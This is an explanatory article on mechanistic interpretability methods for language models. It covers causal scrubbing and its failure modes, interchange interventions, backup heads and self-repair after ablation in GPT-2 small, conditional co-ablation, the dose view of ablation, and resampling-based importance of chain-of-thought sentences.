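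If a node feeds into several others, the algorithm recomputes it separately for each path to the output, so the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. The dataset also limits which swaps are possible. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular surname at three others. Probably no other text on the web matches it, so there is nothing to swap in.

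### Performance recovered

Redwood summarises the result as the share of performance that survives:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's average loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the average loss after all the swaps, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the model's outputs are paired with randomly shuffled labels. A score of 100% means the swaps didn't change the average loss. Scores can be negative or exceed 100%, so they are not true fractions.

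The shuffled baseline is easy to beat. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* notes that it gives a higher loss than a cautious guess based on no information about the input, because confident predictions incur very high loss when paired with the wrong labels.

### A model that checks parentheses

Redwood first tested a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The hypothesis began with three attention heads that pass information directly to the output. Two "counting heads" test whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open as closed ones. A "depth head" tests whether the nesting depth ever goes below zero.

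The researchers then added claims about where these heads get their information. They claimed that the counting heads read only the position of the first parenthesis, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of open parentheses in the string. They also claimed that the depth head reads every position and checks at each one whether the depth, counted from the right, is negative.

| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
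|---|---|
| Roles of the three heads, and the counting heads' source | 88% |
| Roles of the three heads, and the depth head's source | 84% |
| All of these together | 72% |

The shortfalls of 12 and 16 points add up to the 28 points missing from the combined test. More detailed hypotheses tend to score lower because they allow more swaps. The test of the last hypothesis mixed pieces of up to 51 inputs in a single run. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was reasonably accurate but missed some pathways or slightly misidentified some features.

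It is hard to tell from 72% how good the explanation is. The loss was 4.30 with shuffled labels and 1.22 for the scrubbed model. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a predictor that gave every string a 26% chance would have a loss of 0.573. That predictor would recover 87% by the formula above without reading the string. The explanation does better on accuracy, since the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. The scrubbed model still had information about the string, but it was far too confident when it was wrong.

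### Induction heads

The second test concerned induction, a way of predicting repeated text. GPT-style models often split "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If a passage has already mentioned Mr. Dursley and the model reaches "Mrs. Durs", it can find the earlier "urs" and predict the token that followed it, "ley".

An attention head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key at each earlier token, and copies values from the tokens whose keys match best. In the standard account of induction, a head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it, so the earlier "ley" is marked with "urs". An induction head in the second layer uses the current "urs" as its query, finds the matching key at "ley" and copies "ley" as its value. The keys should therefore depend only on the previous-token head, and the queries and values only on the tokens themselves.

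*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes how Redwood tested this account in a two-layer model made only of attention heads, on web text where induction was likely to help. When the researchers ran the induction heads on an unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. Their percentages measure how much of this 0.053 increase each hypothesis avoids, so they can't be compared with the percentages for the parenthesis checker.

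| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

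The standard account omitted matches of more than one token, such as "D" followed by "urs". It also omitted that first-layer heads often attend to the current token and so change how the model represents it. Leaving four first-layer heads intact recovered the most, but it explained little about what those heads do. Three of them mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token, which has nearly the same effect as attending to the current token itself. The last hypothesis treats them as always attending to the current token when the model forms its queries, and again uses the last three tokens for the keys. This more specific explanation recovered 5 points less than leaving the four heads intact.

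In every row, the combined score is within about two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, $0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.90 = 0.36$, close to the measured 35%. If this pattern held more generally, an explanation with ten parts, each 95% right on its own, would recover only about 60%. A low total may reflect many small inaccuracies rather than one large mistake, and the separate scores help distinguish these cases. Here, the claim about queries was clearly the least accurate.

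The researchers chose each revision partly by watching the score, so the rise from 35% to 86% is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance would be. This doesn't weaken the evidence against the standard account, which they took from earlier work.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

The simplest way to get a perfect score is to claim very little. If the interpretation is that the whole model matters and every detail of the input is relevant, only $x$ itself can replace $x$, so the algorithm changes nothing and recovers 100%.

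A less extreme case is a single-node interpretation that gives the right output but doesn't specify how the model computes it. In the earlier example, a hypothesis might include only D and claim that it represents whether either number is above 3. This hypothesis would pass whether the model tests the numbers separately or first finds the larger one. One remedy is to prefer hypotheses that allow more swaps at a given score. Redwood considered giving each hypothesis a budget for how much randomness it could rule out, but had not worked out the details.

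Correlated features are another problem. If the third number is even exactly when the first is above 3, the two features allow the same swaps, and the test can't determine which one A represents. Strong correlations can also hide mistakes. An early version of the hypothesis about parentheses left out the check that the string starts with an open parenthesis, and recovered 88%. Adding the check raised this to 93%, but the 88% didn't show what was missing. The remedy is to find or generate inputs on which the correlated features differ.

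A hypothesis can also benefit from omitting parts of the model that hurt its performance. Some heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for the sentence about Mary and John lower the score of the right name. Suppose a mechanism in the hypothesis contributes 3 to the logit margin, one omitted head contributes 1, and another omitted head contributes $-1$, for a total of 3. If the omitted heads contribute 0 on average after resampling, the scrubbed margin is still 3, so the hypothesis recovers the full margin even though it misses two contributions.

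Breaking up correlated noise can have a similar effect. If a model's output contains a random error $n$ with variance 1, researchers might write it as the sum of two terms, each $n/2$. When the algorithm takes the two terms from different inputs, they become independent, and the variance of their sum falls to $1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$. This makes the scrubbed model more accurate than the real one, which can hide a loss of accuracy elsewhere.

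### A worked example of cancelling errors

Errors can also cancel in the average. Suppose the two relevant numbers are independent and equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, and the correct label is True if either is above 3. B works as the hypothesis describes, but A tests whether the first number is above 5, so the hypothesis is wrong about A.

The real model makes a mistake when the first number is 4 or 5 and the second is at most 3. This happens for $2 \times 4 = 8$ of the 100 possible pairs.

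Now apply causal scrubbing. When the label is False, neither number is above 3, and the swaps do no harm. The label is True for the other 84 pairs. In 24 of these, only the first number is above 3, so the algorithm may feed A any digit from 4 to 9. A gives the wrong signal for 4 and 5, or a third of the time. The chance of a wrong answer whenever the label is True is therefore

$$\frac{24}{84} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 9.5\%$$

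Across all 100 pairs, this makes $84 \times 0.095 = 8$ expected errors, exactly as many as before. The false hypothesis recovers 100%.

However, the errors now fall on different inputs. The scrubbed model usually gets the original 8 pairs right but is sometimes wrong about the other 76 pairs labeled True. About 14.5% of answers change. The average doesn't show this, but comparing the two models' answers on each input would.

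Redwood used the average because, if random noise drives part of a model's behaviour, an explanation would have to account for the noise to match every output, even if the noise has nothing to do with why the model performs well. In the discussion below the appendix, a reader objected that a scrubbed model could compute a cosine instead of a sine and still have the same average error on suitable data. One of the researchers replied that comparing outputs directly wouldn't fix everything. If a model computes $\sin x + \sin x - \sin x$, a hypothesis that includes only one of the terms matches every output but misses two thirds of the mechanism. Comparing individual outputs therefore detects differences that cancel out across inputs, but not components that cancel each other out.

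### Using an adversary to refine hypotheses

To address several of these problems, Redwood proposes using an adversary, a person or program that tries to change the hypothesis's score by making the hypothesis more specific. The combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both the original hypothesis and the adversary's addition allow it. If the original included everything important, the added detail should have little effect on the score.

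In the example with the harmful head, the adversary could add that head to the hypothesis. The scrubbed margin would then fall from 3 to 2, showing that the original explanation was incomplete. The adversary could also require the two halves of the noise to come from the same input, which would restore the noise's full variance.

The appendix includes a more extreme case in which swaps give a model information it never had. The model has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that it can't compute. In easy games, a right answer scores 2 and a wrong one $-1$. In hard games, they score 10 and $-20$, so the model answers "I don't know" and scores 0. If it guesses right half the time in easy games and the two kinds are equally common, its average score is 0.25. Under a false hypothesis, the model's output represents its guess in easy games and the correct answer in hard ones.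 The algorithm can then replace a hard game with an easy one in which the model guessed the right bit, which raises the average score to about 2.6. Strictly, such a large change counts against the hypothesis, but a smaller gain of this kind could offset a real failure.

The adversary doesn't catch the cancelling errors in the digits example. If it adds the true description of A, the scrubbed model gives exactly the real model's answers and still makes 8 errors in 100. The score doesn't change, so the hypothesis appears to be missing nothing. An adversary that picked individual swaps would catch them. It could always give A a 4 when the hypothesis allows any digit above 3, which would raise the errors from 8 to 24 in 100.

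Researchers can redraw a model's graph in many equivalent ways, and Redwood's team did not know how to combine a hypothesis with an addition that relies on an incompatible graph. The team also suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, so they treated a good score as an argument that later arguments could overturn, not as a proof.

### Interchange interventions

Geiger and colleagues present causal abstraction, a related approach, as a common framework for causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis. In their basic test, an interchange intervention, they make the same change to the model and the interpretation, then check whether the two outputs still agree.

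In an interchange intervention on the example with the OR, the experimenter could run the model on (1, 2, 7) but replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4). The same replacement in the interpretation changes "first number above 3" from false to true, so the output should switch from False to True. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because it uses only swaps that should leave the interpretation's values unchanged. Interchange interventions therefore also test whether an activation can produce the changes that the explanation predicts.

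Researchers usually score each interchange separately, so errors can't cancel out. In the example where A actually tests for numbers above 5, the results of random interchanges at A would differ from the hypothesis's predictions 8% of the time. The hypothesis would therefore score 92%, while causal scrubbing gave it 100%.

Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it treats every path to the output separately, so the same component can receive different inputs on different paths. Ordinary interchange interventions don't allow this. Neither test rules out an interpretation that copies the model's whole graph.

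Both methods also depend on someone proposing the right hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of causal abstraction, since researchers who test the wrong correspondences may miss real structure. Distributed alignment search automates part of this work, but it can find spurious directions.

### Negative results and later use

Buck Shlegeris, one of the creators of causal scrubbing, later wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's post that the method's core contribution was negative results about interpretability. The induction heads were not the simple circuit that many people had described, and the team's results on the Mary-and-John task were mediocre. These findings helped persuade the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later. Shlegeris still considered the metric the most reasonable one available, but doubted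 that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model. On this view, researchers should judge work on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks.

Shlegeris suggested that few people had built on the method because it was annoying to implement, made explanations look bad, and served a purpose that most of the field didn't prioritise. A co-author agreed that the bad scores had discouraged people, but pointed to several later uses. The co-author had tested explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and the explanations had held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to check their solutions to two interpretability challenges. This suggests the method can confirm explanations as well as reject them, at least in very small models.

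The scores are weaker grounds for pessimism than they appear. In another comment, one of the researchers regretted having thought they knew how to interpret the percentages, and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but explanations with much lower scores might have been good enough for practical purposes or too incomplete to be useful. The researcher proposed using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help people do something else, such as construct inputs that fool the model. This seems the better test, because a constant guess would have recovered 87% on the parenthesis task.

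Researchers still refer to causal scrubbing, but the available examples suggest they often use simpler tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate causal claims. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), AI agents propose explanations of circuits and write code to check them. The agents' instructions require at least one causal intervention per experiment and give ablation, activation patching and interchange interventions as examples, but not causal scrubbing.

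*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with most of their weights set to zero, which makes their circuits small enough to read. It tests the circuits with mean ablation and states that they are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. It does adopt one requirement of causal scrubbing, that an explanation of a feature should account for how strongly the feature activates, not just when. To test whether the strength matters, it restricts each activation to two values and measures how well the model still does its task.

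## Redundant parts and compensation after removal

When GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, three attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. On the template tested in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit margin is 2.57, and the three heads directly add 2.52 of it. Setting their outputs to zero lowers the margin by only 0.28, even though their direct contribution accounts for almost all of the model's preference for "Mary".

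Eight other heads, the backup name movers, account for part of the gap. They add 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers are removed. Removing only the backups also does little damage. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

| Heads removed | Sum of single-head effects | Effect of removing them together |
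|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group hides the importance of the other. Removing the name movers causes damage of 0.28 while the backups are present, but $1.30 - 0.30 = 1.00$ once the backups are gone. Removing the backups causes damage of 0.30 while the name movers are present, but $1.30 - 0.28 = 1.02$ without them. In both cases the difference is 0.72. This is an interaction effect, damage that occurs only when both groups are missing. In the earlier toy system $y = \max(a, b)$, with both parts equal to 1, all of the damage was of this kind.

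The backups account for only about half of the compensation. GPT-2 small's other 133 heads together lower the margin for "Mary" by 0.77 in the intact model and raise it by 0.39 after the name movers are removed. This change of 1.16 is slightly larger than the backups' change of 1.11.

### From backup heads to self-repair

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found the backups in 2022 by ablating the name movers and checking which later heads changed. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one part.

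McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and resampled the output of one attention layer at a time. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's top answer, which they called the Hydra effect. Compensation can therefore occur without dropout, though dropout may still encourage it.

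They also found that late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to separate these responses. A part $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the output is $y = x + f$. In erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is always 0. In self-repair, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, so the output is $u$ both normally and when $x$ is set to 0. Setting $x$ to 0 therefore leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though $x$ never affected the output under erasure and supplied all of it under self-repair until the experimenter removed it.

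Both kinds of response occur in the Mary-and-John circuit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 10.7, which is head 7 of layer 10. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's score. For example, it makes the model less likely to continue "All's fair in love and" with a second "love". In the Mary-and-John task, it lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers have promoted it. Without the name movers, the earlier prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the head lowers its score by less. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, head 10.7 and a similar head accounted for 39% of the compensation.

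The backup heads instead raise the score of a name they attend to, but attend to it less when the name movers have already copied it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, add that these heads also copy names in ordinary text, so they do more than replace removed heads. One possible explanation is that several heads can do the same task, and a later head does it only if earlier ones have not.

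### Direct effects, normalisation and anti-erasure

To measure compensation, Rushing and Nanda compared two quantities. A head's direct effect (DE) is what its own output adds to the correct token's logit. The total effect of ablating the head also includes every later part's response. Self-repair is the difference between the two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

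If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

In experiments that resampled individual heads in several models on text like their training data, the models compensated on average for the loss of many later-layer heads. The amount of this self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's score.

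Some of this compensation involves no other head or neuron. Just before producing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If what remains grows by a factor $k$, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = (k - 1)\,\text{logit} + k\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $k = 1.02$. Removing the head changes the logit by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Rescaling affects a logit margin less because the margin is usually much smaller than the logits. The same rescaling adds only 0.06 to a margin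 of 3.

Rushing and Nanda also traced part of self-repair to individual MLP neurons. Suppose an early part adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the early part also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. They call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation, but they differed between prompts. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

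They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Two papers from 2026 look for more order in it.

### Conditional co-ablation

The first, *Conditional Co-Ablation*, appeared in July 2026 and starts from a set $S$ of parts that a researcher already knows about, such as the name movers. It ranks every other part by how much more its removal matters once $S$ is gone. Let $z_M$ be the model's logits after removing the parts in $M$, and $z_0$ the intact logits. The effects of removing part $u$ before and after removing $S$ are

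$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

and the score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither $\mathcal{E}$ nor the model's predictions. Computing $\mathcal{E}$ also doesn't require knowing the right answer.

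The method removes $S$ because a backup may look irrelevant until then. The proof uses a small invented model. Let $q$ be 1 while $S$ is present and 0 after its removal, and let $b$ and $n$ be two parts whose activations $a_b$ and $a_n$ both equal 1. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [q + (1 - q)a_b]\,w$$

where $w$ is the contribution that favours the right answer. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Removing $b$ changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero. The same is true of $n$, which does not appear in the formula at all. But when $q = 0$, removing $b$ destroys $w$, while removing $n$ still does nothing. A score based only on a part's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model must therefore give $b$ and $n$ the same value.

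The proof doesn't cover every kind of evidence available in the intact model. The real backups already attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence, and ranking heads by that attention alone identified them very well. But a researcher would have to know what name movers do before thinking to check that attention.

When $S$ contains a single part $s$, the growth in $u$'s effect is exactly the interaction between the two:

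$$\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u = \delta z_{\{s,u\}} - \delta z_s - \delta z_u$$

When $S$ has several parts, the difference is the sum of all the interactions that involve $u$, including those among three or more parts. For the three name movers and 141 candidate heads, computing this difference for every candidate takes 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the intact run, instead of a separate test of every combination.

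The score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best attribution method applied only to the intact model, a gradient-based estimate of each head's effect, scored 66.5% on this measure. Measuring the size of each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 75.8%. Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after the removal, since the gradient method reached 93.8% with the same comparison. Even so, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups.

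The heads that an ablation brings out depend on which heads it removes, not just on how much damage it does. The experimenters tested this by removing 16 wrong sets of three heads, selected from 5,000 random sets, that matched the name movers in depth in the network, damage to the margin and size of the change in the output. The average score was about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

To test whether the response helps, the experimenters then removed the name movers while freezing chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not react. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the eight highest-scoring heads lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation. Freezing the gradient method's eight heads lowered it by 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. A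 large loss therefore shows that the frozen heads' responses were helping, but not that those heads are backups.

The method's advantage is less clear outside this circuit. In twelve further tests, some on other mechanisms, the score usually agreed with the repair measured by freezing, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing four induction heads along with the ten highest-scoring heads did, on average, 6.7 times as much damage as removing the same four along with ten random heads. But heads chosen by the gradient method in the intact model did just as well, with a factor of 6.9.

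### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain the same kind of compensation without appealing to spare parts. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that the later parts were already responding to the part before it was removed, and that ablation only makes this response visible.

They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core, Ahmad and colleagues turned its signal down in steps. If a core neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. They set the activation to

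$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

and call $\lambda$ the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $-1$ it has its value for the partner statement, and at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two.

At each dose they measured how much a later part contributed to the margin in favour of the right verdict. To do this, they replaced the part's value with its value on the partner statement at the same dose and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the contribution was roughly a straight line:

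$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The term "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no information, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the part responds to the core. A part with negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, which contributes less when the core signal is stronger, and a part with positive $\gamma$ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

Take an invented part with own $= 1$ and $\gamma = -3$:

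- At $\lambda = 1$, the intact model, it contributes $1 - 3 = -2$, so it opposes the right verdict.
- At $\lambda = 0$, it contributes 1.
- At $\lambda = -1$, it contributes $1 + 3 = 4$.

The part follows the same rule throughout. At a dose of one half it contributes $-0.5$, halfway between $-2$ and 1. An experimenter who compared only the first two cases would see a harmful part become helpful after an ablation, and might wrongly conclude that a backup had switched on.

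### Where ordinary ablations fall on the axis

Any replacement value $v$ corresponds to some dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then $m = 4$, and $\Delta = -4$ for the true statement. If the average over the dataset is also 4, mean ablation gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives a dose of $2 \times 4/(-4) = -2$, which is past a full swap. For the false statement, $\Delta = +4$, so zero ablation gives a dose of $+2$ and strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove.

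Mean ablation is neutral only on average. If another pair has activations of 5 and 4.5, the midpoint is 4.75 and $\Delta$ is $-0.5$. Replacing the true statement's value with 4 then gives a dose of $-3$. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation gave doses of up to 5.1 in absolute value. The replacement value therefore affects how much compensation an experimenter sees, and the same method can give a different dose on every input.

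### How well the law holds

Of the 81 later parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. One neuron in Mistral-7B, for example, lowered the margin by about 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 at a dose of 0, and by almost nothing at a dose of $-1$.

The figure of 68 is weaker evidence for a straight-line response than it appears, because a part counted if it had a clear slope, even if its response was curved. Better evidence comes from lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$, which explained 65% to 91% of the variance at doses of 0.5 and $-0.5$, depending on the model. A quadratic through the same three points predicted those results considerably better. The response is therefore smooth and roughly linear within this range, and it levels off outside it. Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts for their links to words about truth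 and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ among other parts.

They repeated the test on the Mary-and-John circuit, using two of the name movers as the core and swapping the names. Seven of the ten later heads they examined followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest was head 10.7, with a slope of $-0.89$, seven times the size of the next. This fits McDougall and colleagues' account of a head that suppresses whatever the name movers promote.

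### Recruited backups or released opposition

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes compensation as dormant backups becoming active, while Ahmad and colleagues describe it as the release of opposition that was already present. Both accounts predict that some later parts will help more after the removal, depending on which part is missing. They differ on what happens when the experimenter removes only some of the signal. The table compares three invented parts.

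| Part | Contribution at $\lambda = 1$ | At $\lambda = 0.5$ | At $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight that opposes the answer (own $= 1$, $\gamma = -3$) | $-2$ | $-0.5$ | 1 |
| Counterweight that looks dormant (own $= 3$, $\gamma = -3$) | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Switch that turns on below $\lambda = 0.25$ | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The second part fits both descriptions. Like a dormant backup, it contributes nothing in the intact model, but only because its own contribution and its response to the core cancel. The invented model in the proof behaves the same way, since the importance of $b$ is $1 - q$, which grows steadily as $q$ falls. Only the third part contradicts the dose law. A small contribution in the intact model therefore doesn't show whether a part follows the law. To find out, the experimenter has to weaken the primary part slightly and see whether the suspected backup responds.

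*Conditional Co-Ablation* ran a similar test by scaling down the name movers in quarter steps. The further damage from removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This rise is almost linear, as the dose law predicts. But these figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and a collection of switches with different thresholds could produce the same line.

The freezing experiment can't distinguish the accounts either. Suppose removing the core moves the first part in the table from $-2$ to 1. Freezing that part at $-2$ would then lower the margin by 3, even though it is a counterweight, not a backup. In a related test, freezing a selection of heads that often included head 10.7 caused a loss of 1.62, more than freezing the documented backups did.

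The conditional score is also likely to miss strong counterweights because it measures the size of an effect without its sign. If size is the squared contribution, the first part's size falls from 4 to 1, giving a score of $-3$, while the second's rises from 0 to 9, giving a score of 9. The method is therefore good at finding parts that look dormant, but it may overlook much of the compensation that comes from weaker opposition.

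Head 10.6 is a possible exception to the dose law. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses it as the example of a dormant backup, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. This may be because their intervention changes which name the name movers copy, whereas zeroing the name movers also removes any signal that a name has been copied. A head that responds to that signal would react to zeroing but not to the swap. The evidence for an exception is thin, however, because all ten heads had reliable slopes when Ahmad and colleagues ran the same test with a different reference point.

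Neither account has been tested broadly. Conditional co-ablation can be checked against documented backups only in the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, and a researcher has to supply the primary set. The evidence for the dose law comes from one true-or-false task in four models and from ten heads in GPT-2 small, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that real switches may exist elsewhere. For now, a graded response has better support than a switch. But it is misleading to describe the backups as a group as "opposition", since they already slightly favoured "Mary" before the name movers were removed.

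### What follows for removal tests

Because other parts can compensate for a removed part, an unchanged result shows only that the model can produce the same result without it. To conclude that the part contributed nothing, an experimenter would also need to check its direct effect and remove it together with any parts that might compensate, and even then an unknown backup could remain.

How to interpret a small effect from removing a part depends on the kind of compensation. Suppose a head directly adds 1 to the margin, but removing it lowers the margin by only 0.3. If a later neuron was already subtracting 0.7 in response to the head, then 0.3 is the head's correct net effect in the intact model, and the direct effect overstates it. If a backup added 0.7 only after the removal, the head did contribute 1, and the ablation understates its contribution. Both cases give the same two measurements,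 and freezing the later parts at their intact outputs doesn't distinguish them, because the margin then falls by 1 either way. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs to know whether the later part was already affecting the margin before the removal.

Comparisons between parts are also unreliable. If one head adds 2 and another adds 0.5, but the model repairs 90% of the damage from removing the first and none from removing the second, ablation gives effects of 0.2 and 0.5 and reverses their order. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about finding circuits, where the researcher only decides whether a part belongs to the circuit. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will rarely hide them, though it can change the decision for borderline parts.

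An explanation meant to predict what a model will do after an intervention is incomplete unless it includes the parts that compensate, even those that make little difference in the intact model. A circuit that omits the backups may reproduce the intact model's answers but respond differently from the model when a researcher removes the name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the resulting fall in the margin differed by 0.47 between the full model and a circuit without the backups. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50.

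## Deleting a reasoning step and sampling the rest again

When a step is deleted from a language model's written reasoning, the model can compensate by writing the step again. This repair is visible in the text, unlike compensation among the model's internal components.

### One chain of thought is one draw

Because a model samples its text at random, the same question can lead to different chains of thought and different answers. Suppose a model answers 19 in 60% of runs and 20 in the other 40%. Two runs with nothing deleted will disagree 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). If an experimenter deletes a sentence, runs the model once and gets a different answer, the change is almost no evidence that the sentence mattered.

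Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of thought is not enough to support causal claims. An experimenter can't list every chain a model might write, but can hold the text fixed up to some point, sample many continuations, and compare how often each answer occurs.

### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of a sentence $S_i$ as follows:

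1. Keep the chain up to and including $S_i$, sample 100 continuations, and record their answers.
2. Cut the chain just before $S_i$ and sample 100 continuations, each of which starts with some new sentence $T_i$.
3. Discard the continuations in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$.
4. Compare the two distributions of answers.

For the third step, a separate model turns each sentence into a vector. Two sentences count as different in meaning if their vectors are less similar than the median pair in the dataset. The score is

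$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}[P \| Q] = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

where $A$ is the answer with $S_i$ in place, $A'$ is the answer after the cut, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Without the third step, a sentence that the model almost always writes at that point would look unimportant, because most continuations would simply put it back.

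One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 110 in binary and each of the other four becomes 0110. Counting four binary digits for every 6 gives 20, which is wrong. The reasoning of the model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was leading to 20 until its thirteenth sentence, which proposed converting the number to decimal first. The share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply after that sentence.

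An older method interrupts the chain and forces the model to answer immediately. It misses the importance of this sentence because the model has not yet done the conversion. Across 20 chains on ten maths problems, the forced-answer method gave calculations the highest scores, while resampling gave higher scores to planning and backtracking. The two results are compatible. A calculation supplies the number, but once the model has written a plan, it will do the calculation anyway, and will probably redo it if someone deletes it.

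*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that divergence also rises when probability moves between wrong answers, so a large divergence doesn't always mean that a sentence helped the model get the right answer. A small divergence is ambiguous too, since a strong model may reach the right answer from any point in the chain, and then no single sentence will appear to matter.

### Ideas that return after deletion

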